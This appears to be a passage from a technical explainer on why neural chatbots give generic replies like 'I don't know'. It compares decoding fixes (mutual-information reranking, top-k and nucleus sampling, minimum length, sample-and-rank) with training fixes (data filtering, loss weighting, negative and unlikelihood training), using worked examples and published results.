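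4. **Check the calibration.** If the model's top words are right much less often than their probabilities imply, it is over-confident, and a confidence penalty is worth trying. To judge the penalty fairly, the evaluator should compare it with the same amount of further training without it.

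## Choosing replies differently from the same model

When the sampling test suggests that the search is causing the generic replies, developers can change how the program picks a reply, which takes much less computation than retraining. The oldest fix re-scores the candidate replies so that common ones lose their advantage. Later fixes choose each word at random from the more likely ones, or stop the decoder from ending a reply too soon.

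### Maximum mutual information

The mutual information between a message and a reply compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\log\frac{p(S,T)}{p(S)\,p(T)} = \log p(T|S) - \log p(T)$$

The two sides are equal because $p(S,T) = p(S)\,p(T|S)$. The value is positive when the reply is more likely after this message than it is in general. Li and colleagues added a weight $\lambda$ to control how heavily a reply pays for being common:

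$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \{\log p(T|S) - \lambda \log p(T)\}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary rule, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is pure mutual information.

Bayes' theorem gives a second form. It says that $\log p(T) = \log p(T|S) + \log p(S) - \log p(S|T)$, and substituting this into the rule gives

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T|S) + \lambda\log\frac{p(S|T)}{p(S)}$$

The probability $p(S)$ is the same for every reply to a given message, so the program can drop it:

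$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \{(1-\lambda)\log p(T|S) + \lambda \log p(S|T)\}$$

The first form needs a language model that estimates how common each reply is in general. The second needs a backward model that predicts the message from the reply. With exact probabilities, the two forms would always choose the same reply. They differ in practice because each uses a different trained network, with its own errors.

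The Saturday example shows what $\lambda$ does. "I don't know" makes up 2% of the answers to that message and 0.5% of replies in general. "I work Saturdays" makes up 0.4% of the answers and, let us say, 0.001% of replies in general. "Seeing my sister" is also at 0.4%, but at 0.002% in general. The scores under the first form are:

| λ | I don't know | Seeing my sister | I work Saturdays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
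| 0 | −3.91 | −5.52 | −5.52 |
| 0.2 | −2.85 | −3.36 | −3.22 |
| 0.3 | −2.32 | −2.28 | −2.07 |
| 0.5 | −1.26 | −0.11 | 0.24 |

"I work Saturdays" overtakes the stock phrase when $\lambda$ exceeds $\log 5 / \log 500$, or about 0.26. The stock phrase is 5 times as likely as "I work Saturdays" after this message but 500 times as likely in general, so a fairly small weight is enough.

A large weight causes a different problem. Suppose only 0.01% of people give some odd reply to the Saturday message, but that reply makes up one in ten million replies in general. Its score overtakes that of "I work Saturdays" at a $\lambda$ of about 0.8. The closer $\lambda$ gets to 1, the more the rule favors replies simply because they are rare.

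Li and colleagues didn't train on the rule, because they expected that to be difficult and wanted to adjust $\lambda$ without training a new network for each value.

### Why the first form penalises only the opening words

The term $-\lambda \log p(T)$ penalizes fluent replies as well as generic ones, since a good language model gives both a high probability. In theory this should do no harm while $\lambda$ is below 1, because an ungrammatical reply should also have a very low $\log p(T|S)$. In practice, Li and colleagues found that $\log p(T|S)$ did not penalize some ungrammatical replies.

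This can happen at a single word. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and both models give a sensible next word a probability of 30%, so it scores −0.60. Suppose also that the chat model gives a misplaced word 0.1%, which is too high, while the language model correctly gives it 0.00001%. The misplaced word then scores −6.91 + 8.06 = 1.15 and beats the sensible one. The rule magnifies the chat model's errors on improbable words, where its estimates are least reliable.

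Li and colleagues' solution was to apply the penalty only to the first $\gamma$ words:

$$\log U(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} g(k)\log p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}), \qquad g(k) = \begin{cases}1 & k \le \gamma\\ 0 & k > \gamma\end{cases}$$

(The paper multiplies the probabilities themselves by $g(k)$, which would make the product zero for any longer reply, so it presumably means the logarithms.)

Li and colleagues gave two reasons for penalising only the first few words. First, the influence of the message fades as the reply grows, so the first few words largely determine the rest, and penalising them adds the most variety. Second, ungrammatical passages tended to appear late, especially in long sentences. The Saturday example supports the first reason. Once the decoder has written "I don't", "know" has a probability of 71%, so a penalty has most of its effect by steering the decoder away from that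 opening. They also tried reducing the penalty gradually, but this worked no better than a sharp cut-off.

### Why the second form can only rerank

The backward model can only score complete replies, and there are far too many possible replies to score them all. Li and colleagues therefore used ordinary beam search to generate an N-best list, then reranked it using $\log p(S|T)$. The candidates are mostly grammatical because the plain model produced them, but the reranker can only choose from that list. If the list for the Saturday message held only "I don't know.", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir.", no weight on $\log p(S|T)$ could produce a specific answer.

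A long list is the obvious protection, though Li and colleagues found that cutting the beam from 200 to 20 barely mattered on Twitter. BLEU fell only from 5.90 to 5.76. (Those figures don't match the 5.22 they report in their main comparison, perhaps because they come from different data.)

*Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017) uses a model to estimate, while a reply is still incomplete, the backward probability of the finished reply. The decoder uses this estimate at every step. This did better than reranking after decoding, because specific candidates were still on the beam at the end. In one example, reranking gave "i don t know where it came from", while the new method with a high weight on the estimate gave "it 's a very old house in paris".

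### Results on Twitter and subtitles

Li and colleagues also added a reward for length to both forms and tuned the weights to maximise BLEU on separate conversations. These are the results on Twitter:

| System | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain model, beam search | 4.31 | .023 | .107 |
| Plain model, greedy search | 4.51 | .032 | .148 |
| First form (language model) | 4.86 | .033 | .175 |
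| Second form (backward model) | 5.22 | .051 | .270 |

The second form more than doubled distinct-2 and raised BLEU by about a fifth. The first form improved much less, and its replies were only slightly more varied than those from greedy search, which needs no extra computation.

The set-up favoured the new rules in two ways. Their weights were tuned for BLEU, which was also the final test measure, while the plain model apparently had no weights to tune. The test messages and references were also selected partly for interestingness, so dull replies were likely to score lower.

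The human comparison described earlier is better evidence. Judges preferred the second form to the plain model by 0.11, although their instructions favoured specific replies.

On film dialogue the order of the two forms reversed:

| System | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain model | 1.28 | .0056 | .0136 |
| First form | 1.74 | .0184 | .066 |
| Second form | 1.44 | .0103 | .0303 |

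The paper reports a BLEU gain of 28.2% for the second form, but a rise from 1.28 to 1.44 is only 12.5%. A score of 1.64 would fit the reported gain, so either 1.44 or 28.2% is probably a misprint. The first form did better either way. Li and colleagues think the N-best lists for film messages were too bland for reranking to help much, a weakness to be expected from the second form's design.

The paper's randomly chosen examples give a fair idea of the quality. For the film line "How much time do you have here?", the plain model answered "I don't know." and the first form answered "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." For "I'm losing my grip", the plain model replied that it didn't know what the speaker was talking about, and the first form replied "I'm the only one in the world.", which is less generic but hardly a better answer. When one of the MMI systems was asked its name and age, the candidate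 replies included "Blue!" and "Long." The paper's text and caption disagree about which form this system used.

### Relevance or diversity?

Khayrallah and Sedoc object that the second form doesn't address diversity. The backward model measures relevance, because it scores how predictable the message is from the reply. In Grice's terms, it enforces the maxim of relation, not the maxim of quantity. They also argue that if a model ranks "I don't know" above the replies in its own training data, researchers should fix that fault before decoding.

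The objection is correct for a single message. In the Saturday example, MMI with a $\lambda$ of 0.3 answers "I work Saturdays" every time, which is no more varied than always answering "I don't know". Variety across different messages does rise as a by-product, because replies that depend on the message differ when the messages do. Distinct-2 measures this kind of variety on a test set, and a user who keeps hearing the same phrase would notice its absence.

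Reranking doesn't reliably make replies more varied, either. In *SMRT Chatbots*, Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) trained a transformer on DailyDialog and reranked lists of 100 candidates with a backward model. Reranking lowered the share of distinct word pairs from 11.6% to 10.1% and multi-reference METEOR from 12.8 to 12.7. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 and chose 0.1 because it gave the best automatic quality scores.

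That choice may explain part of the result. In the Saturday example, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 is too small to prevent the stock phrase from being chosen, and there is little reason to raise it when tuning for overlap with references. The experiment therefore shows that MMI can fail when tuned in the usual way, but it doesn't show that a larger $\lambda$ would have left the replies just as bland.

The candidates matter at least as much as the weight. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, took their candidates from random sampling instead of beam search. They drew 16 replies per message from a model with 345 million parameters and kept the one with the highest backward probability. On 6,000 messages from Reddit, the results were:

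| Replies from | BLEU-4 | distinct-2 | Mean length (words) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy search | 4.6% | .263 | 12.2 |
| Beam search | 7.9% | .487 | 11.3 |
| 16 samples, reranked | 3.9% | .456 | 17.2 |
| People | 7.5% | .630 | 13.1 |

Reranking produced much more varied replies than greedy search, with a slightly lower BLEU score. Human judges sometimes preferred the reranked replies to those that people had written. The researchers suggest this was because many of the human replies were erratic or referred to internet memes the judges didn't know.

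With DialoGPT, beam search gave replies as varied as reranking did, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiment it was the dullest method. One likely reason is that the DialoGPT team had removed from the training data any replies made up almost entirely of very common phrases, so the model's most probable reply was less often a stock phrase. The team also tried training the model to maximise the backward probability directly, but it learned to repeat the message. Reranking largely avoids this because it can choose an echo only if the plain model has already produced one.

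### Sampling from the likelier words

Plain sampling reproduces whatever the model has learned, including its mistakes. Nearly all of the tens of thousands of words in a vocabulary are wrong at any given position. Each wrong word has a tiny probability, but these probabilities add up, and one bad word can derail the rest of the reply. Three methods reduce this risk.

Temperature changes every probability. If the network's raw score for word $i$ is $z_i$, its probability at temperature $\tau$ is

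$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

No temperature above 0 removes a word completely.

Top-k sampling draws each word from the $k$ most probable candidates, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used it with $k = 10$ to write stories. Beam search had produced common phrases and text repeated from the training set, and unrestricted sampling had introduced unlikely words that the model couldn't recover from.

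Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely words until their total probability reaches a threshold $p$, instead of keeping a fixed number $k$, so the number of words kept changes from step to step. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* explains that a small fixed $k$ discards most of the reasonable words when there are hundreds of them. When only one or two words make sense, a large $k$ lets in bad ones, and rescaling then makes them more likely.

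The Saturday example has both kinds of position. "I" has 22% of the probability at the first step, and thirty other words have 2% each. After "I don't", only three words are possible. Suppose the rare replies begin with many different words, each below 2%. Working through the steps gives these chances:

| Method | Chance of "I don't know" | Chance of a rare reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 100% | 0% |
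| Top-k, k = 10 | 11% | 0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 3.6% | 0% |
| Plain sampling | 2% | 18% |

Both cut-offs remove the rare replies, where most of a real model's mistakes would be. They also make the stock phrase more common, because they never remove its words. Top-k sampling with $k = 10$ raises the phrase's share more than fivefold, because at the first step it discards 21 of the 30 openings that lead to good answers.

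*The Curious Case* measured these effects on GPT-2 Large, a general language model, by having it continue passages from the web. The first column of numbers is the perplexity of each method's text, as scored by the same model. The second is the share of continuations that ended in a repeating loop. The third, HUSE, combines the model's probabilities with human ratings to measure how hard the output is to tell from human text, and higher is better.

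| Method | Perplexity | Loops | HUSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy search | 1.5 | 73.7% | – |
| Beam of 16 | 1.5 | 28.9% | – |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% | .19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.8 | 0.3% | .94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% | .97 |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% | .67 |
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% | – |

Human text was far less probable than beam search output and somewhat more probable than plain samples. A good method should therefore produce text with a probability between those two, and nucleus sampling came closest to human text. The passages were up to 200 tokens long, so the findings on looping are much less relevant to a ten-word chat reply than the findings on perplexity.

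### Minimum reply length

A simpler method keeps beam search but blocks the end symbol until the reply reaches a set length. The decoder then can't stop at "I don't know" and has to extend it or begin differently.

The developers of BlenderBot tested this in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. They had their 2.7-billion-parameter model talk to itself under different settings, and crowd workers chose which of two speakers they preferred. There were about 140 judgments per comparison:

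| Minimum length (tokens) | Preferred over no minimum |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 40 | 82% |

With a minimum reply length of 20 tokens, beam search did as well as sampling. Top-k sampling won 50% of comparisons against it, and a method like Meena's won 52%, a difference well within noise. Much of beam search's disadvantage in chat may therefore come from its short replies.

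The effect also appeared in conversations with people. Without a minimum reply length, the model tied with Meena on engagingness, and with a minimum of 20 tokens it won 75% of comparisons. Against conversations between two humans, the minimum raised its wins from 21% to 49% of comparisons. The people chatting with it also wrote more, at 16.3 tokens per turn instead of 11.3.

Judges' preference for longer replies, described earlier, explains part of this, but how much is unknown. The model's replies averaged 21.3 tokens, barely over the minimum, so it usually stopped as soon as it could. Human replies averaged 18 tokens.

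Longer replies can also contain stock phrases. In 100 conversations, the BlenderBot model with a minimum reply length used "Do you have" 110 times and "lot of fun" 39 times. In a similar number of turns, people used the first phrase 6 times and never used the second. The developers say that workers didn't find this boring because they saw only short, separate conversations. A minimum length prevents the shortest non-answers, but a user who comes back every day would still see the same phrases.

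### Meena's sample-and-rank

Adiwardana and colleagues trained Meena only to predict the next token. To reply, Meena samples 20 candidates at a temperature of 0.88 and sends the most probable one, a method they call sample-and-rank.

They compared it with beam search by giving the same model one question, "Why do you like the ocean?" The top beam-search reply was "Why don't you like the ocean?" Eight of the other nine were small variations on that or on "I don't like the ocean. I love it.", and the ninth added "It's beautiful" to the question. Sampling gave ten quite different replies, including one about the smell and one about a move to Hawaii to study marine biology. Even the shortest, "It's pretty and soothing," answered the question.

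The researchers chose this single question, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't measure it. The paper also lists length-adjusted scores for these replies, from −1.70 for the best beam-search reply to −17.90 for the tenth sample. These can't be averages per token, though the paper describes them that way. A model with a perplexity of 10.2 averages about −2.3 per token on human text, and an average of −13, which is within the listed range, would mean a typical token probability of about one in 400,000.

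In the Saturday example, picking the most probable candidate partly brings the original problem back. "I don't know" is more probable than any other reply, so it is chosen whenever it is among the 20 samples, which happens 33% of the time if the temperature is ignored. With 400 samples it happens practically every time, and the method becomes a slow way of finding the mode. With one sample, the method is plain sampling, and the stock phrase appears only 2% of the time but a rare reply appears 18% of the time. Taking more samples therefore reduces nonsense but makes replies blander.

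Adiwardana and colleagues found that a moderate number of samples worked best. Drawing 20 samples instead of one raised SSA by about 10 points. Drawing 400 made sensibleness worse and added little more specificity. Judging by the Saturday example, specificity should have fallen instead, so stock phrases may not have caused the problem at 400.

Two further changes raised SSA without retraining the model. Top-k sampling with $k = 40$ and a temperature of 1 raised it from 72% to 74%. A rule that deleted candidates repeating an earlier turn then raised it to 79%, compared with 86% for people. Together, these changes added 7 points to what sample-and-rank had already gained.

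### Does a better fit make replies less generic?

Adiwardana and colleagues trained versions of Meena with different sizes, architectures and amounts of training, and compared each version's perplexity with its SSA. Perplexity explained 93% of the variation in SSA when people chatted freely with the models and 94% on fixed messages. Models that predicted human conversation better also gave more specific replies, and perplexity explained 94% of the variation in specificity on fixed messages.

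This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that likelihood training itself produces generic replies. Perplexity is another form of the training loss. If lowering the loss made replies blander, the best-fitting Meena should have been the blandest, but it was the most specific. The result agrees with the matching argument that the model with the lowest loss uses stock phrases exactly as often as people do.

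*The Curious Case* predicts the opposite. It argues that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text is never the most predictable text, and larger models trained word by word are therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Its measurements support the claim about human text, but they compare that text with the output of a search for probable text, whereas the Meena models sampled their replies. The two findings are compatible if the fault lies in searching for the most probable reply. Meena's answers about the ocean also suggest this, since beam search gave poor replies from the model with the lowest perplexity.

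All the models came from one family and used sample-and-rank, so the correlation is not evidence about other decoding methods. Adiwardana and colleagues say it's unclear whether the trend continues at lower perplexities. They removed every message that occurred more than 100 times from the training data, which would have deleted most short stock replies. A model that closely fits data without stock phrases would naturally give specific replies, and the correlation might be weaker on raw subtitles.

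The BlenderBot results also count against using perplexity as a stand-in for human ratings. The 9.4-billion-parameter model had a lower average perplexity on four conversation datasets than the 2.7-billion one (8.6 against 9.0), but it won 67% of comparisons with Meena on engagingness, while the smaller model won 75%. When workers compared the two directly, they preferred the smaller one 56% of the time. The two were level on which speaker sounded more human. These results are a reason for caution but don't refute the use of perplexity, because the perplexity gap is small, engagingness isn't the same as SSA, and the models used beam search with a minimum length. Decoding had a larger effect, as changing only the minimum length raised the 2.7-billion model's share against Meena from 50% to 75%.

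### What later work found about sampling and quality

Sampling doesn't rescue a weak model. Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*, tested it on an encoder-decoder network trained on OpenSubtitles, much like the models that made generic replies famous. They produced ten replies to each of 100 film lines with each method and asked three people per reply whether it was fluent, adequate and interesting. The scores are averages of yes-or-no answers:

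| Method | Fluent | Adequate | Interesting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | .95 | .62 | .34 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | .75 | .42 | .39 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | .76 | .40 | .39 |
| Plain sampling | .55 | .30 | .39 |
| People | .80 | .73 | .64 |

Plain sampling halved the adequacy score and made the replies only slightly more interesting. Several forms of beam search designed for variety did no better on interest. One that bars each new search from repeating the partial replies of earlier ones raised distinct-2 within each set of ten from .45 to .74, but its interest score stayed at .34. Judges rated all ten candidates, and a chatbot would send only one, so each method's best reply may have been better than these averages. Still, the gap between .39 and the human score of .64 suggests that the search was not this network's only problem. This result fits the view of Meena's developers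 that sampling works only when perplexity is low enough.

Text quality also rises with probability only up to a point. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers rate GPT-2's 30-token continuations of news text. Ratings rose with the text's log-probability up to about −58, a typical probability of 14% per token, and then fell. They call this the "likelihood trap". Less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond that point, so random sampling would almost never produce such text, but a search for the most probable text would.

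They then compared sampling methods at equal levels of diversity, using more than 38,000 paired ratings. Plain sampling was the most diverse and the worst rated. When diversity was high, temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling were about equally good. When it was low, nucleus sampling was best, followed by top-k and then temperature. A method can look better only because its setting was more cautious, which makes many older comparisons doubtful. The raters agreed only weakly (kappa = .20), but this matters less for averages over thousands of ratings.

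They also built a sampler that favoured whole texts of high probability but rejected any beyond the turning point. It did worse than every other method, so the usual methods don't succeed just by choosing texts of the right total probability. Excluding unlikely words as each word is chosen also seems to help.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give a mathematical reason for discarding unlikely words before sampling. A language model computes scores for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't represent every possible distribution, and it gives a little probability to some words that should have none. They proved that discarding words below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining word has a true probability above zero. Their method uses this limitation to identify possible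 words without a threshold. It did better than threshold methods in automatic and human evaluation when sampling was close to greedy search.

With current models, an evaluator can also change how replies are chosen by changing the prompt. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting several answers from Qwen3 models: sampling them independently, asking for them all in one pass, and asking for one at a time while showing the model its earlier answers. The task was school mathematics, where several derivations can reach the same answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of distinct word sequences was 44.5% with independent samples, 73.1% in one pass and 63.4% one at a time. Accuracy stayed at 90% to 91%.

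Asking for answers one at a time also cut the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 94% to 73%. Part of the gain in variety may come from the settings for the independent samples, which used a temperature of 0.6 and both cut-offs, all of which narrow the choice of words. But Lee and colleagues' chat experiment also found a gain, with models giving about twice as many different meanings when the prompt asked for different replies.

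## Changing the training data or the training objective

If random samples from a model are as generic as its beam search output, changing how replies are chosen won't help much, and developers have to retrain the model. They can remove generic replies from the data, change the loss to discourage them, or give the model more information about the conversation.

Filtering the training data and most changes to the loss deliberately make the model's reply probabilities differ from how often people use those replies. In the Saturday example, people say "I don't know" 2% of the time. To stop beam search from returning it, a repair has to lower its probability below 0.4%, the probability of each specific reply.

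### Filtering the data by entropy

Csaky and colleagues filtered with the entropy score described earlier, but with the roles swapped, so that it measures how varied the messages before each reply $T$ are:

$$H(T) = -\sum_i p(S_i|T)\log_2 p(S_i|T)$$

Here $p(S_i|T)$ is the share of the reply's occurrences that follow the message $S_i$. If a reply occurs once after each of three different messages, every share is 1/3 and the entropy is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58. Csaky and colleagues set the threshold for DailyDialog at 1, so the filter removes this reply. A reply that occurs a hundred times after the same message has an entropy of 0, so the filter keeps it.

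The threshold is low, but about 87% of the lines in DailyDialog score 0, mostly because they occur only once. Filtering on the reply side removed 6.98% of the message–reply pairs. The filter matches exact strings, so it keeps non-answers with unusual wording. Csaky and colleagues also tried grouping similar sentences and computing the entropy of each group, but this did worse than exact matching. One group, which they had to leave out of the filtering, contained more than 5,000 lines with little in common.

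They then trained the same transformer on the full and the filtered data and tested both on the unfiltered test set, with each model at its lowest held-out loss:

| | No filter | Reply filter | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length (words) | 8.6 | 10.9 | 14.1 |
| Word entropy (bits) | 7.30 | 7.67 | 8.39 |
| KL divergence | .330 | .286 | 0 |
| Similarity to the message | .538 | .584 | .602 |
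| distinct-1 | .0290 | .0266 | .0488 |
| distinct-2 | .149 | .150 | .362 |

Most scores moved towards the human ones, but distinct-1 fell because the replies got longer. Multiplying it by the mean length gives the number of different words per reply, which rose by about 16%. Distinct-2 hardly changed and is less than half the human figure.

Filtering out messages that draw many different replies gave worse scores than no filtering on several metrics. For example, KL divergence rose to .462. This may be because the filter also discards the varied replies to those messages.

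The results on the other two datasets were weaker. On Cornell Movie-Dialogs, the reply filter removed 7.4% of the pairs and doubled distinct-1, but only from .0005 to .001, compared with .040 in human replies. KL divergence worsened from 2.29 to 2.53. On Twitter, the filter removed 1.8% of the pairs, distinct-2 fell from .0062 to .0046, and the average reply grew from 20.6 words to 29.0, about twice the human length.

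Csaky and colleagues did no human evaluation, and random human lines do well on most of these measures. The best evidence of real improvement is the rise in similarity to the message on DailyDialog, where random lines scored lowest. Even on filtered data, Khayrallah and Sedoc's untuned model scored "I don't know" above most of the human replies it had trained on.

The main side effect to check for is the loss of ordinary short replies. "Thank you" suits many messages, so the filter removes it, and the model may answer a compliment with something odd. Rating the sensibleness of replies to greetings, thanks and yes-or-no questions would detect this, and comparing the mean length of the model's replies with that of people's replies would detect the rambling on Twitter.

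### Giving common replies less weight

A gentler option is to keep every reply but count the common ones less. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Less Generic Responses in Neural Conversation Models*, multiply the loss for each reply by a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\text{loss} = -w(T)\log q(T|S)$$

To get the weight, they first score each reply by its frequency and length:

$$\Phi(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.33\max(0,\,n-3)} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.33\,|\ell-\bar{\ell}|}$$

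Here $n$ is how often the reply occurs in the whole dataset, $\ell$ is its length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length. The first term shrinks once a reply occurs more than three times, and the second shrinks for very short or very long replies. Dividing a reply's score by the highest score among the replies to the same message gives its weight $w$. For example, among the replies to a message praising single life, "I think so", which occurs 30 times, gets a weight of .149, while a ten-word reply about being single for 23 years gets 1.

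The effect on a perfectly fitted model is easy to work out. The weighted loss is lowest when

$$q(T|S) = \frac{w(T)\,p(T|S)}{\sum_{T'} w(T')\,p(T'|S)}$$

so the model learns the human shares multiplied by the weights. If "I don't know" has a weight of .15 in the Saturday example and every other reply has 1, its share falls from 2% to about 0.3%, while "Seeing my sister" stays at about 0.4%. Any weight below .2 is enough to change the most probable reply.

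Yahui Liu and colleagues trained encoder-decoder models on seven million message–reply pairs from Chinese social media. Three annotators rated replies to 500 new messages, counting a reply as acceptable if it was readable and relevant. The share of acceptable replies rose from 42% to 55%. The share rated both relevant and interesting rose from 10.6% to 18.1%, which is a more useful result because a generic reply could count as relevant. On another 100,000 messages, "I don't know, either" appeared 847 times, down from 3,296. Maximum mutual information increased the count to 4,404.

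Most of the gain seems to have come from the length term. Acceptance stayed at .42 with the frequency term alone, because only about 0.5% of training replies occurred more than three times. Acceptance reached .51 with the length term alone. So the method worked largely by teaching the model to avoid short replies, and it has the same weaknesses as setting a minimum reply length.

In another control, Yahui Liu and colleagues tested the one-to-many property by keeping only one random reply per message, and acceptance again stayed at .42. The ambiguity remains because the model still learns from thousands of similar messages with different replies.

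Padding is the side effect to test for. When Yahui Liu and colleagues continued training a model only on long replies, its output became less fluent and less grammatical. A drop in fluency would lower the fluency ratings, which stayed at 1.96 out of 2 in the main experiment.

### A penalty for ranking a random reply too high

Wu and colleagues, whose derivation blamed the training loss, add a comparison with a wrong reply. For each training pair they draw a reply $T^-$ at random from the whole dataset and use the loss

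$$-\log p(T|S) + \lambda\max\{0,\ \log p(T^-|S) - \log p(T|S) + \gamma\}$$

The second term is zero when the real reply beats the random one by at least $\gamma$. They set $\gamma$ to 0.18, which means the real reply has to be about 1.2 times as probable, and $\lambda$ to 0.1. (Their formulas for the gradient have the two cases the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the method should start from the loss.)

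Suppose the real answer to the Saturday question is "Seeing my sister". A random line about lost keys is far less probable, so it adds nothing to the loss. If the random line is "I don't know", and it is five times as probable as the real reply, the penalty is $0.1 \times (\log 5 + 0.18)$, or about 0.18. The penalty therefore mostly affects replies that are probable after almost any message, but it doesn't affect them often. If "I don't know" makes up 0.5% of all replies, and the program draws four random replies per pair as Wu and colleagues did, "I don't know" is drawn for about one pair in fifty.

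Besides raising the share of informative replies, the penalty cut the share of usable but generic replies from 20.5% to 15.4% and of unusable ones from 52.5% to 48.2%. Adding maximum mutual information to the penalty lowered the informative share from 36.4% to 33.9%, so the gains from the two methods don't simply add up.

The penalty treats every random reply as wrong, although a stock phrase may be a good answer to the message. The model could learn to avoid acceptable replies and give irrelevant ones instead. The share of replies that annotators call unusable is the important measure of this risk, and it was still very high, at 48.2%. Training also took twice as long.

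### Negative training

Filters and weights rely on counts from the training data, but a phrase that is rare there can dominate a model's output. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, therefore count what the model produces. Starting from a trained model, their program repeats these steps:

1. Generate a reply $\hat{T}$ to a training message with greedy search.
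2. Work out what share of the last 13,000 or so generated replies were identical to it.
3. If the share is above a threshold, such as 1%, adjust the weights $\theta$ to make that reply less probable, and then take an ordinary training step towards the human reply $T$.

With a learning rate $\eta$, the two adjustments are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\hat{T}|S), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\log p(T|S)$$

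Once the phrase falls below the threshold, the program stops pushing it down.

He and Glass measure success by the max-ratio, the share of test replies that are the most common reply. On Switchboard, a set of transcribed phone calls, it fell from 37.4% to 9.8%, compared with 10.0% for human replies. On film subtitles it fell from 20% to 0.6%, close to the 0.47% for human replies. Perplexity rose slightly, from 42.8 to 44.3 on Switchboard and from 70.8 to 75.7 on subtitles.

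The replies also became more varied overall. Ent-3, the entropy of three-word sequences, rose from 2.42 to 6.03 on Switchboard, still well below the 9.65 for human replies. Maximum mutual information scored about the same (6.23), but its most common reply still made up 23% of the output.

In He and Glass's experiments, the model at first produced long, ungrammatical replies. Every bad example contains the end symbol, so penalizing those examples made the model less likely to stop. Removing the penalty on that symbol made replies extremely short, so they reduced it to a tenth instead. Measuring mean reply length would reveal either fault.

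Irrelevant replies were harder to prevent. When a speaker mentioned wanting to breed a dog with a champion, the original model answered "i don't know" and the retrained one answered "i think it was". The new reply lowers the max-ratio but doesn't answer the speaker. Relevance ratings, or a backward model that predicts the message from the reply, would reveal the problem.

Human judges compared 300 pairs of single replies per dataset. On Switchboard they preferred the retrained model 36.4% of the time and the original 18.3%, and called the rest ties. On subtitles the figures were 22.6% and 19.0%. With 300 comparisons, the subtitle difference is well within what chance could produce, although He and Glass describe the margin as significant on all three of their datasets.

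### Unlikelihood training

Negative training lowers the probability of a whole reply. Unlikelihood training, from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, lowers the probability of chosen words at each position:

$$-\log p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}) - \alpha\sum_{c\in C_k}\log\big(1-p(c \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. $C_k$ is a list of unwanted words, and the second term grows as the model gives them more probability. With $\alpha = 1$, an unwanted word with a probability of 22% adds about 0.25 to the loss, and one with a probability of 90% adds 2.3.

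Welleck and colleagues first trained the model with a penalty on words that had already appeared in the text. They then had it write continuations and penalised the words in any sequence it repeated. On Wikipedia text with greedy search, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from .442 to .058, compared with .006 in human-written text. When both models used beam search, crowd workers preferred the new model's continuations 82% of the time.

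They conclude that the likelihood objective is at fault, partly because the loss depends little on which word ranks first. The Saturday example supports this, since the loss barely changed when the stock phrase no longer ranked first. They also report that the model's top prediction was a word from the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. This evidence is weaker, because even a model with perfect probabilities can show such a gap. Its most likely words are more predictable than the words people choose.

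Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the method to the overuse of common words in chat. They scaled the penalty for each word by

$$\beta(w) = p_{\text{model}}(w)\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(w)}{p_{\text{human}}(w)}$$

where the probabilities are the word's shares of the model's recent output and of human text. The penalty applies only to words that the model uses more often than people do. The table shows results on conversations based on PersonaChat. "Frequent" words are the commonest ones that together make up 40% of human text, and the "rarest" make up the last 10%. F1 measures the overlap with the reference reply.

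| Training and decoding | Frequent | Rarest | Perplexity | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood, search | .491 | .068 | 11.4 | .199 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 100, search | .430 | .071 | 12.5 | .190 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1,000, search | .399 | .073 | 14.4 | .174 |
| Likelihood, plain sampling | .394 | .101 | 11.4 | .141 |
| People | .400 | .100 | – | – |

With the strongest penalty, the model used frequent words as often as humans do, but its use of the rarest words barely increased. When asked which system they would rather talk to for a long conversation, workers significantly preferred the unlikelihood models.

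The row for plain sampling is the most informative about the cause. Samples from the unchanged model used frequent and rare words almost exactly as often as people did, so the model had learned the right word frequencies and the search had distorted them. Sampling had the lowest F1, which Margaret Li and colleagues count against it, but overlap with a single reference is a poor measure of sample quality.

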